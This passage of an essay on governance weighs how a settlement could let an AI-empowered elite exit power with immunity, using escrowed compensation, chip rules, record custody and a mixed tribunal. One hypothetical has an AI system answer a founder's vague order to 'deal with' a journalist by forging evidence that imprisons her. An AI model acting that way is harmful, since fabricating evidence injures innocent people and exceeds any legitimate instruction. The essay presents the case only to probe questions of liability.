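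Code is perhaps most useful for compensation. A program could pay the elite from an escrow account and delete the elite's protection in the same step, so that neither could happen without the other. This would remove much of the doubt about payment if the program controlled both the money and the protected right. It could delete a chip rule directly, but a transfer of shares might still need an official to update a register. As with the key thresholds, the lock would also have to prevent a smaller quorum from changing the compensation clause.

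No program can settle what counts as a "concealed crime". Suppose a company founder told his AI system to "deal with" a journalist, and the system forged evidence that sent her to prison. He didn't list the forgery when he exited and says he never knew about it. The system's records might prove what he typed and when, but not whether he expected a forgery, whether he should have checked, or whether failing to ask amounts to concealment.

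The elite could deposit its systems' records with a neutral custodian when it exits and publish a digital fingerprint of them, so that any later changes could be detected. However, it might delete the most incriminating records first. The settlement could include a presumption that missing records were deleted to hide wrongdoing, but then an innocent person could lose immunity because of an ordinary disk failure.

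People would therefore have to judge, and neither side should choose all the judges. The settlement could set up a mixed tribunal like the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal. Technical inspectors could decide whether a chip was undeclared, leaving the tribunal to decide whether someone hid it on purpose. An AI system could search the records for the inspectors and the tribunal, but neither side would want to rely on a system the other had built.

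The chips should also wait before acting on a ruling of forfeiture, perhaps for six months, so that the person can appeal. The settlement needs a default in case the tribunal stops working because a government has arrested its members or nobody has replaced those who died. Keeping the protection in place would reward an elite that sabotaged the tribunal, and ending it would reward a government that did. A foreign court could appoint new judges when either side fails to do so, with only bodily safety and freedom from arrest guaranteed until those judges start work.
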